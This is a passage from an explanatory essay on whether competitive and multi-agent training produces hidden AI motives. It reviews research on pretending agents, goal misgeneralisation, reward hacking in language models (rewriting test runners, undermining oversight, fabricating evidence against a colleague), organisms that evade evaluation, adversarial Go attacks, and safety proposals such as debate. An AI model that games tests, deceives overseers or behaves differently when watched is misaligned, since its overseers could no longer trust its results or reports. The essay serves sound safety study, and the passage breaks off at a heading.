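A simple model shows why rewarding good behaviour might not decide between the two outcomes. Suppose the network contains two possible ways of choosing its actions. One, $H$, is honest and has no interest in hoarding. The other, $F$, feigns obedience. Each has a weight $w$ that represents its influence, and after each task training multiplies that weight by an amount that grows with the average reward $R$ it earns. After $n$ tasks, the odds between them are

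$$\frac{w_H'}{w_F'} = \frac{w_H}{w_F}\,e^{\,\eta n (R_H - R_F)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of training. During fine-tuning, $F$ does exactly what $H$ would do, so $R_H = R_F$ and the exponent is zero. If the odds of honesty were 1 to 4 at the start, they are still 1 to 4 after a million tasks.

This model is a big simplification because it treats the network as two complete agents whose shares training adjusts. In a real network, the same numbers contribute to many kinds of behaviour, so learning to run a company could accidentally weaken or strengthen the old motivation. The model also never changes the starting odds, so its result depends entirely on a number that nobody can measure.

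A small difference in reward can also break the tie. Suppose that pretending lowers the agent's reward by an average of 0.001 per task, perhaps because the agent sometimes takes resources when it wrongly thinks nobody is watching. With $\eta = 1$, 10,000 tasks multiply the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so odds of 1 to 4 become roughly 5,500 to 1 in favour of honesty.

But a third possibility, a pretender that never slips, would earn the same reward as the honest agent, so the penalties would remove only the careless pretender. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* describes this danger in a story about a company that trains a powerful AI system on human feedback. The company catches the system trying to seize control and gives it a large negative reward. Cotra expects this to make the system more patient and calculating, so that researchers see fewer warning signs afterwards.

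### Agents that ran past the coin

Such ties occur in real training, and they don't require any pretence by the agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that headed for the coin would earn the same reward as one that headed right.

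The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Such a system can do more harm than one that just gets stuck.

Another of their experiments is closer to Ngo's prediction about resources. An agent collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, which were its only source of reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it pursued keys as an end rather than just a means of opening chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the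 keys were now useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had.

Saying that these agents wanted keys or wanted to go right may make them sound more unified than they were. In the CoinRun agent, two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall, and it did so all 114 times that it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that predicted future reward, which had guided the agent's training, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall.

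The mistake was also easy to prevent. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, similarly reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

Such a small change won't always be enough. If the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level in only one level out of a thousand, an agent that ignores coins loses at most 0.1% of its reward, and training may stop before it corrects such a small loss. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for average reward is susceptible to goal misgeneralisation when such situations are rare enough. It recommends concentrating training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible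 result. An agent that ignores coins falls far short in the unusual levels, however rare they are, so this method keeps training on them. In theory, an ideal version of the method is guaranteed to be robust, but the existing versions still sometimes produced the wrong goal, though less often than ordinary training.

All these remedies need situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions, and a reward that favours the right goal. Both are easy to provide when the right goal is to reach a coin. In Ngo's simulated world, the designers would have to decide what an agent should do when gathering more resources conflicts with a better goal, and they may be unable to specify that goal.

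### Goals left over from earlier training

CoinRun had one stage of training, but the chief executive example depends on what happens when a second stage follows. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this with agents in small mazes. In the first stage, each agent learned to reach an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a black diamond. Most agents then had a second stage of the same length with a different object. Brown and Young put the 108 trained agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs of objects in all, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

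The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and for about 90% of the held-out pairs, they could use these scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. Training hadn't required this consistency, and the agents had never faced a rival, so fairly consistent preferences can appear without competition.

Features from the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when they had nothing to do with the second goal. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object changes its features' values until the total reaches a target $c$. If we treat all features alike, the update is

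$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + \frac{c - \boldsymbol{\phi}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\phi}\rVert^2}\,\boldsymbol{\phi},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ lists the features' values and $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ has a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest.

Suppose the target is 2 and every value starts at 0. Training on a black diamond gives "black" and "diamond" a value of 1 each. Training on a red cross then gives "red" and "cross" 1 each and leaves the other two unchanged. The agent now values the black diamond as much as the red cross, although it was last trained only on the cross. If the second object is instead a red diamond, "diamond" already supplies 1 of the 2 points, and the remaining point is split equally, so "diamond" rises to 1.5 and "red" gets only 0.5. Brown and Young saw the same pattern in their agents, where an old value that still worked grew stronger and kept a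 new one from forming.

This supports Ngo's claim that a second stage can add a goal without removing the first. But these second stages never penalised the agent for going after the old object, whereas developers training an AI chief executive would presumably penalise hoarding. The experiment also doesn't show that earlier goals are especially durable. The two stages were equally long, and a version of the model that ignored their order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. The results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with each agent trained only once.

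### Language models that learned to cheat

The most discussed evidence from a larger system concerns *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. One trick was to end the program before the tests could run, so that the tests appeared to pass.

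The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's researchers then took models that had learned to cheat and gave them ordinary safety training based on human preferences. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled a chat, as the safety training did, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Training may have changed the models' behaviour in situations like those it covered and had less effect elsewhere, so the models weren't necessarily pretending. Either way, a developer who ran only the chat tests would have been misled.

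Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but its misbehaviour on other tests fell by 75–90%. This is unusually direct evidence that the reward doesn't determine a system's aims, because the models were rewarded for cheating with or without the added instruction but behaved very differently elsewhere.

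Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), later tried to reproduce these results at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. Most training runs produced cheating, but wider misbehaviour varied a lot between models and tests. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could invent evidence against a human colleague to expand its role. One model did so in 65% of trials, but its scores on several other tests stayed below 10%.

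Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, and runs in which it never learned to cheat showed no such increase. Inoculation prompting kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that never cheated, although Golechha and colleagues had measured no benefit from the method.

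Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the problem. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterwards the model described cheating favorably, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it ended up more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with overall scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated views may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

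The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They trained two large models on a wide variety of programming tasks without telling them about any ways to cheat, and both models found some themselves. One often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Yet on the six tests of misbehaviour from Anthropic's study, both models scored about the same as before training, close to zero on nearly all of them. They also didn't cheat consistently in new settings, where they often tried one trick and gave up.

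Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks and only a slight preference for using them. They suggest that the documents in the earlier studies may have taught models to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character. If so, the wider misbehaviour depends on associations learned from text, which an agent trained without text wouldn't have. Anthropic's result is therefore weak evidence that competition alone would produce harmful motives, but better evidence that later training can leave a problem in place where nobody tests for it.

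Whether later training corrects bad behavior depends on the case. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and it almost stopped giving harmful answers to the standard questions. When they asked for answers in the form of code, it still gave harmful ones, but only 0.41% of the time. Mixing the good examples with the bad ones from the start worked far less well. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when the format resembled code.

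Developers who train groups of agents now also look for flaws in their rewards. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning for groups of agents that share a reward, cites Anthropic's study as a reason to do this. Its developers checked their tasks before training but found many problems only when the agents started to exploit them. The developers made 305 fixes in all. In some tasks, the agents could find the answer, for example because the correct repair was still in a project's history of changes.

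### Whether AlphaZero is a counterexample

AlphaZero trained extensively through self-play, yet it shows no sign of having goals outside the board games it plays. If competition produced lasting motives, we might expect to see some trace of them in AlphaZero.

Ngo answered this in a footnote to *Multi-agent safety*, observing that agents for Go and StarCraft don't seem to have very general cognitive skills. His argument is about agents that have developed such skills in a rich world. AlphaZero did learn concepts that are useful in most games of chess. Ngo and colleagues cite research that found a representation of "king safety" in its network. This is the sort of concept we would expect from the argument, but it applies only to chess.

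This answer keeps AlphaZero from counting against the argument, but it leaves the argument without a positive example. Nobody has built an agent with general skills by competition alone, so nobody knows what motives such an agent would have. The hide-and-seek agents offer a hint that Ngo would not have predicted. The hiders' practice at building shelters gave them no head start on a new shelter-building task, though it should have if building had become a motive in its own right.

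### Whether evolution is a good guide

Ngo used human evolution to support both his claim about motives and his claim about correction. Over a very long period, evolution gave people general skills and strong drives, although almost none of today's jobs existed then. People can now learn a job in a few years, but that learning leaves drives such as hunger in place. Langosco and colleagues similarly note that evolution selected for having descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love, which used to go along with having descendants and are easier to pursue.

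The comparison is weakest on whether later training can remove a motive, which is where Ngo most needs it. A person's education doesn't alter their genes, so drives with a genetic basis would be expected to survive it. But fine-tuning a network can change the same numbers that the first stage of training set, including any that produce an unwanted motive. Networks also learn by gradient descent, which works out how each number affected the score and adjusts them all together, whereas evolution selects only among whole organisms, according to how well they reproduce. Evolution also had no designer who could notice that people had started to care about the wrong thing and change the conditions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

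Still, the argument about how motives form doesn't depend on evolution, because the key-collecting agent learned by gradient descent to pursue a means for its own sake. The evidence from trained networks on whether such motives would resist correction is more mixed than the human example suggests. Brown and Young's agents kept old preferences that nobody had trained against, but training on the 10,000 chat examples removed most of GPT-4o's harmful answers.

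### Whether honesty is easier to learn

An honest chief executive only has to work out what its employer wants and do it. One that is pretending to be honest also has to keep track of its own goal, judge whether anyone is watching, and decide when to stop pretending. If training favours simpler ways of earning the same reward, it should favour honesty.

Ngo would reply that training makes small changes to an existing network, so what matters is which outcome is closer to that network. If the agent already wants resources and plans ahead, pretending may be the smaller change, even if an honest agent would be simpler to describe. This reply depends on the assumption that the desire for resources is firmly in place before fine-tuning begins.

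There is some evidence that good behaviour can spread by itself. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, which then also followed them in French. This may be because "follow instructions" is a simpler rule for a network to learn than "follow instructions in English". But they point out that the same preference for simple, broad rules could apply to a harmful goal.

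Pretence can also be much simpler than the objection assumes. Ngo and colleagues mention an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The organisms came to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped their unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. They had no plans and no concept of an evaluator. They needed only a detectable difference between the test and the rest of their lives, and a penalty that applied only during the test.

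## Why agents trained only against each other may not understand people

Even an honest agent has to understand what people are asking for. Leike wrote that agents trained from scratch wouldn't know much about human values. This lack of knowledge is a separate problem from bad motives.

Suppose designers want such an agent to run a shop without cheating the customers. The agent would have to learn a human language, then what shops, customers and prices are, and then which ways of making money from a customer count as cheating. None of this would have helped it win its games, so the designers would have to teach it all before they could ask the agent not to cheat.

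A society of agents like the one Sutskever imagined might develop some of these ideas by itself. But agents that invent a language and rules about property or promises among themselves have no reason to invent the same ones we did.

### How private conventions form

Suppose two players are looking for a prize hidden in the left or the right box. The sender sees where it is and turns on a red or a blue light. The receiver sees only the light and opens a box. Both get a point if the prize is in that box. Red could mean left and blue right, or the other way round, and either convention works perfectly if both players use it.

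Let $p$ be the probability that the sender signals as if red means left, and $q$ the probability that the receiver reads the light that way. They find the prize with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Before training, $p$ and $q$ are both about 1/2, so the players succeed half the time. A small increase in $p$ changes their chance of success by $2q-1$ times that increase. If $q$ drifts up to 0.51, training pushes $p$ up, which then pushes $q$ up further, until both reach 1. If $q$ drifts down to 0.49 instead, both fall to 0. What red ends up meaning therefore depends on chance, and both outcomes earn a perfect score in self-play.

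If agents from separate training runs are then paired, half the pairs will share a convention and always find the prize. The other half will have opposite conventions and never find it, so they do worse than if the receiver had ignored the light and guessed.

### Opposite meanings for the same hint

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players score up to 25 points by building five coloured stacks in the right order. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they use a limited number of hints to tell each other, for example, which cards are blue. The game ends if they play three wrong cards.

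In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents to play a card game, using the same self-play method but different random starts and slightly different networks. The agents averaged 23.97 points when they played with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when they played with one another. In one pairing, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

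Their remedy was to prevent agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In Other-Play, an agent still trains with a copy of itself, but the program shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every game. A hint that one player gives as "blue" may reach the other as "green", so a private code based on blue stops working. If $J$ is the team's expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies and $\phi$ is a random relabelling, the two methods maximise

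$$\text{self-play: } J(\pi^1, \pi^2), \qquad \text{Other-Play: } \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine. It scores 1 with a copy of itself, but only about 0.11 on average with a stranger who has settled on one of the nine at random. An agent trained with Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both players can pick out without agreeing beforehand.

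In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score of separately trained agents playing together from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted which cards were playable raised the score to 22.07.

The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two. The test was small, and people still lost all three lives in 45% of their games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 85% with the self-play agent.

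Other-Play also requires designers to know which labels are interchangeable. Some agents got around the shuffling by using a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". People also depend on many arbitrary conventions, such as red for stop, and shuffling the colours can't teach an agent these conventions, though it can keep the agent from inventing conflicting ones.

### Cooking with people

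*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why success against human opponents had hidden this problem. An agent that expects everyone to play as it does can benefit from human mistakes in a competitive game but be hurt by them in a cooperative one. In a competitive game, the agent might choose a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and get 7 if the person replies badly. In a cooperative game, it might choose a move that earns the team 8 points if its partner continues perfectly, but only 1 if the person does something else.

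The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens that test different kinds of coordination, such as staying out of each other's way in a small space or dividing up the work. They trained some agents by self-play, some in a small population of agents, and some with a network that had learned to imitate people from recordings of human pairs. They had only 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen, and they set aside about half to train a separate imitator for testing.

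The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test imitator. The agents that had practised with a model of human play did much better with the imitator than the self-play agents did.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agents trained on human play scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the two in the rest. Their overall advantage over the self-play agents was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but only after the researchers removed 41 games across the three kinds of agent, mostly because people weren't trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people worked out what the self-play agents were doing and adapted to them.

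Some of the failures were simple. In a ring-shaped kitchen, each self-play agent usually expected everyone to move in one particular direction, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. The agents had the same goal as their human partners, but the people had to do all the adjusting.

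The experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because a few recordings and a crude imitator were enough to make a difference. But the agents only had to learn how people move around a kitchen, and an agent would need to know far more than that to run a shop honestly.

### Drifting away from English

An agent can also lose a human convention it has already learned. When Facebook's two negotiating networks both learned from their scores, their messages drifted away from English.

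Those scores depended only on how the two sides divided the items. If one network began repeating the word "ball" to ask for more balls, and the other learned to respond to the repetition, they could keep making good deals, and the reward would give them no incentive to return to English. Keeping one network fixed helped because a frozen imitator of people responds sensibly only to messages that resemble what people write. But Lewis and colleagues left it to future work to make the messages more varied while keeping them close to human language.

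### Go programs that lose to weak players

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the best Go programs were not close to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can exploit, even an unfamiliar one. It had been reasonable to hope that they were close.

Their target was KataGo, a publicly available program that learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any person. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as the adversary began to win. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

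Amateurs can beat the adversary, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, with KataGo set to a strength the researchers judged much greater than that of the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary's one trick is to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the adversary captures the ring. People can easily learn to see the danger.

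People can also learn the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. This qualifies Carroll and colleagues' point about competitive games, because an opponent's bad moves help an agent only if it can answer them. KataGo had trained against opponents that never tried this plan.

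In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only lightly. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network, even when the network searched much more deeply.

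Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on ring positions.** A new adversary won 56% of its games against KataGo's version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat the version of December 2023 in 91% of games, at a lower search setting, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.
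- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained an adversary, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated the process. The final program nearly always beat the earlier adversaries. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, then won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.
- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network works by combining small local patterns, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The researchers trained a program with another design, a vision transformer, and it lost 78% of its games to a version of the same trick.

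The defences made attacks take more computing power, and they worked well against tricks the program had already practised against. But the programs still misjudged new rings that differed from the old ones in ways that hardly matter to a person. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way gives a program little reason to explore, but they can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

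### Less rational and less predictable

This is evidence against Omohundro's picture of advanced systems as perfectly rational agents. KataGo had one clear goal, fixed rules and an enormous amount of practice, yet it still had the kind of vulnerability he expected advanced systems to remove. It doesn't learn between games, so a person who knows the trick can keep using it. An agent trained in a simulated society would face far more kinds of situations and would probably have more such vulnerabilities.

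This limitation is somewhat reassuring, because an agent can deceive its designers only if it can predict what they will notice and how they will react. An agent that can't predict which way a cook will walk isn't ready to do this. People might also find tricks that defeat a dangerous agent.

KataGo's history gives designers reason to be cautious. Many players had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before the team trained a program to look for them. KataGo's estimates of its chances also gave little warning, because they often changed only when it was too late to save the ring. If an agent like this controlled something important, good results in ordinary conditions would be weak evidence of how it would act when someone behaved unexpectedly, and its mistakes could do harm whatever its goals were.

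### Training with more varied partners

Designers don't have to train an agent only with copies of itself. In fictitious co-play, a popular method, they first train several agents by self-play and save copies of each at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then practises with all of these copies, so it has to cope with beginners, experts and different conventions.

Agents trained this way in one kitchen tend to fail when the layout changes slightly. Carroll and colleagues had suggested varying the kitchens instead, since an agent that has to work anywhere might need more general ways of cooperating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, without human data. It scored higher with people than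 agents trained with varied partners did, and people rated it the best to cooperate with.

Varying the kitchens doesn't eliminate private conventions, though. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that some agents trained this way still preferred to go clockwise round the ring-shaped kitchen and others anticlockwise. The researchers therefore varied the partners as well as the kitchens, and trained the agent to predict what would happen next, which depends partly on what its partner does. In games with 73 people in two kitchens it hadn't trained in, this agent scored higher on average than five others. The players also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

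These results count against the strong claim that an agent trained without human examples can't learn to work with people. But they come from short games in small kitchens, and researchers more often test such agents with other agents than with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether rankings from those tests still hold when the partners are people.

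Hanabi has been harder. Self-play programs average as much as 24.61 out of 25 points when playing with copies of themselves. But in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues still describe playing well with people as an unsolved problem. To measure progress, they built human-like test partners from more than 147,000 recorded games.

Human data does seem to help agents cooperate with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), agents that used models of human play did better than human experts at playing with a wide range of strangers, although experts were still better partners for one another. But using human data this way means the agents are no longer trained from scratch.

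Varied partners may also share the same goal and differ only in how they pursue it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the quickest way to score, so every partner in the training population makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts making tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners ruins it. The proposed solution is to add partners with other preferences, including ones that score badly. That is easy when the choice is between onions and tomatoes, but for an agent that deals with people more generally, designers would need to know in advance which preferences to include and then build partners that have them.

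## Proposals for making competitive training safe

Some safety researchers also proposed shaping an agent's motives while it is still competing, by changing the simulated world so that competition would favour agents that listen to people. Others wanted to use competition as the safeguard, by having AI systems expose one another's mistakes.

### Rewarding obedience from the start

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo suggested putting human instructions into the simulated world. During the long first phase of training, people or characters representing them would give the agents orders, with a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying.

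Ngo wanted many of these orders to conflict with what the agents already wanted. An agent that gathers food for its own sake will look perfectly obedient if it is only ever ordered to fetch food, and training can't distinguish it from an agent that cares about the order. If half the orders are to leave food alone or give it away, the gatherer fails half the time and training favours the agent that follows orders. Researchers separated two goals in much the same way when they moved the coin in CoinRun. Ngo thought it might even help to include orders that people would hate to see an agent follow in real life, so that it learned to put instructions above everything else.

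Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, replied that these agents might do what Ngo feared from the AI chief executive. An agent that already wants to survive and gather resources only has to learn that obedience helps it do both. It will then give away food on command, because it would lose more by refusing. Orders that oppose an agent's motives therefore expose an agent that gathers food blindly, but not one that considers the consequences of refusing.

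Ngo agreed that this was a concern but thought timing would make a big difference. Training an agent as a chief executive might begin when 99% of its training was over, while training on instructions could begin after 20%, when the agent's other motives would have had much less time to form. The figures were only a rough guess, and an agent might learn to want resources well before the 20% mark because resources are so often useful.

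Another commenter pointed out that in a world where agents obey a voice from the sky, a clever agent will climb a tree and shout "bring food". Training would then favour agents that distrust any order not in the exact format they are used to. This would prepare them badly for real people, who phrase requests in many ways.

Ngo also proposed building obedience into the way agents divide their work. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated to do alone. A worker earns the same reward but hears only short commands from the planner. The planner's instructions change partway through, and each worker serves many different planners, so a worker does best if it keeps listening and doesn't settle on its own goal. Ngo acknowledged that the workers might learn to obey artificial agents and not people. The Hanabi agents' conventions failed with unfamiliar partners, which is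 a reason to take this risk seriously. In the introduction to *Shaping safer goals*, his series on these ideas, Ngo called them "speculative brainstorming" and said he wasn't confident in any of them.

### Inspecting the agents before use

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) combines this approach with a second safeguard. Developers would train agents in a world that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction, then check them for deception before deployment. They would do this with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a network is computing. If they found deception, they could discard the agent and start again.

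Hubinger doubted both steps. It is hard to predict what behaviour a complicated society of agents will settle into. Even if the designers produced cooperation, the agents might cooperate with one another but not with humans, just as humans might not cooperate with aliens.

He thought the tools could plausibly catch an agent with a mistaken goal, such as running to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but probably not one that was actively trying to fool them. To prevent deception from starting, developers would probably have to build the checks into training. Doing so carries the risk, described by Cotra, of removing only the deception that gets caught.

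Training in a world rich enough to teach all this might also cost much more than language-model training, especially if the features that make the world safe also make it harder to simulate. Hubinger thought developers might have to accept the expense if only reinforcement learning could produce powerful AI, which he considered an open question.

### Steering an open-ended process

Clune, who had proposed algorithms that generate AI by themselves, also co-wrote one of the first papers on making such algorithms safe. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) ask whether designers can control a process that is useful because it surprises them.

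What the designers want, what the training process rewards and what the resulting agents want can all differ. In ordinary training, the first two are usually close. For example, someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended simulation, designers might want a helpful general intelligence but reward agents for surviving and reproducing, because they guess that this will eventually lead to intelligence. The designers' influence is therefore indirect, like that of a regulator trying to shape an economy.

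Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether an agent should want what its training rewarded. Evolution rewarded people for reproducing, but people use birth control and care about justice, art and love. If we cared only about reproducing, we would lose most of what we value. A gap between the reward and the agent's aims can be good when the reward was only a means to an end. But we can't tell from the human case which way an artificial agent's aims would diverge, and they could just as easily be worse.

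Biology offers mixed evidence about whether people can control open-ended processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of such a process quite quickly. But the cane toads released in Australia did enormous ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. To study the question, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a simulation for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random events. If the copies end up very different, designers have little hope of predicting what a particular run will produce. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the field as too young for more than a few confident recommendations.

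Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, return to the problem for agents built on language models. By the definition they adopt, an open-ended system keeps producing things that become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning. A safety test can therefore go out of date. Their examples include an agent that began deleting a user's emails after an instruction to ask first dropped out of its limited working memory. That failure came from the memory limit and not from open-ended training, so it is only an analogy, but it shows how an agent can lose a safeguard while running.

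### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed keeping self-play but changing the game. Two copies of an AI system each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each copy has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, people can ask the system for an answer without holding a debate.

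Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that expedited service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of either point but can judge both.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A mathematical example shows how this could work even when the judge knows very little. Suppose Alice says there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000. The true number is 168, but the judge has no time to count them. Alice has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The correct figures are 95 and 73, but hers must add up to 170, so at least one is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in the same way. After about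 ten splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A range of a trillion numbers would take only about 40 splits.

More generally, let $H(q,x,y)$ be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question $q$ after she says $x$ and Bob replies $y$, and 0 otherwise. Alice can be sure of winning if

$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

meaning that she has a statement $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$. Longer debates add further layers of statement and reply. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters and enough rounds, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees only one side's answer can settle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The researchers stressed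 that this was an analogy, since real AI systems don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

The one formal experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that could see only six pixels of each picture, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. The experiment tests only a small part of the proposal, because the debaters relied on search, had no training, and couldn't lie about the pixels.

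### How a liar could win

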